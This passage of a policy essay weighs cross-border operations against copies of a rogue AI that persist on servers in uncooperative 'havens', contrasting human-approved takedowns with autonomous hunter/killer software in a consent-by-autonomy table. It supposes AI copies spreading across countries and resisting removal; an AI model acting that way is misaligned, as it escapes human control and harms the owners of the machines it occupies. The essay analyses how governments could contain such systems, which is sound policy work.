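Vermeer's paper shows that a response can cross borders without permission and still not be autonomous. An electromagnetic pulse would damage machines in several countries without those countries' consent, even though people would make every decision. Autonomous software also need not breach sovereignty, since a state may let it clean machines on its own territory.

| | People approve the targets or the method | Software chooses its own targets |
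|---|---|---|
| The country has consented | The French clean-up of PlugX | An automatic clean-up under an agreement made in advance |
| The country has not consented | The 50-server shutdown | Welchia, or a hunter/killer AI sent into a haven |

Entering machines in another country without its consent risks diplomatic protests, criminal charges against the officers and countermeasures, and sets a precedent for other governments to do the same. An autonomous program might also repeat its errors and be impossible to recall. A government that accepts both sets of risks cannot easily repair the damage from a mistake, because the machines are in a country that has already refused to work with it.

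The two risks rarely need to be taken together. Speed matters most outside havens, where new copies appear on the machines of companies and people who want them gone. These owners and their governments can consent in advance, and software could then act within limits they set. Inside a haven, the copies may sit for months on servers whose addresses investigators already know, as part of Stark's network did. The delay there is political, so a few extra hours for an officer to check the list would matter little. If a government decided to enter, it could use software to prepare the operation and have people approve it.

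Pursuit would have to be autonomous only if copies moved every few hours among several countries that all refused to act, faster than officers could confirm each new address. Nobody has shown that current AI systems can do this.
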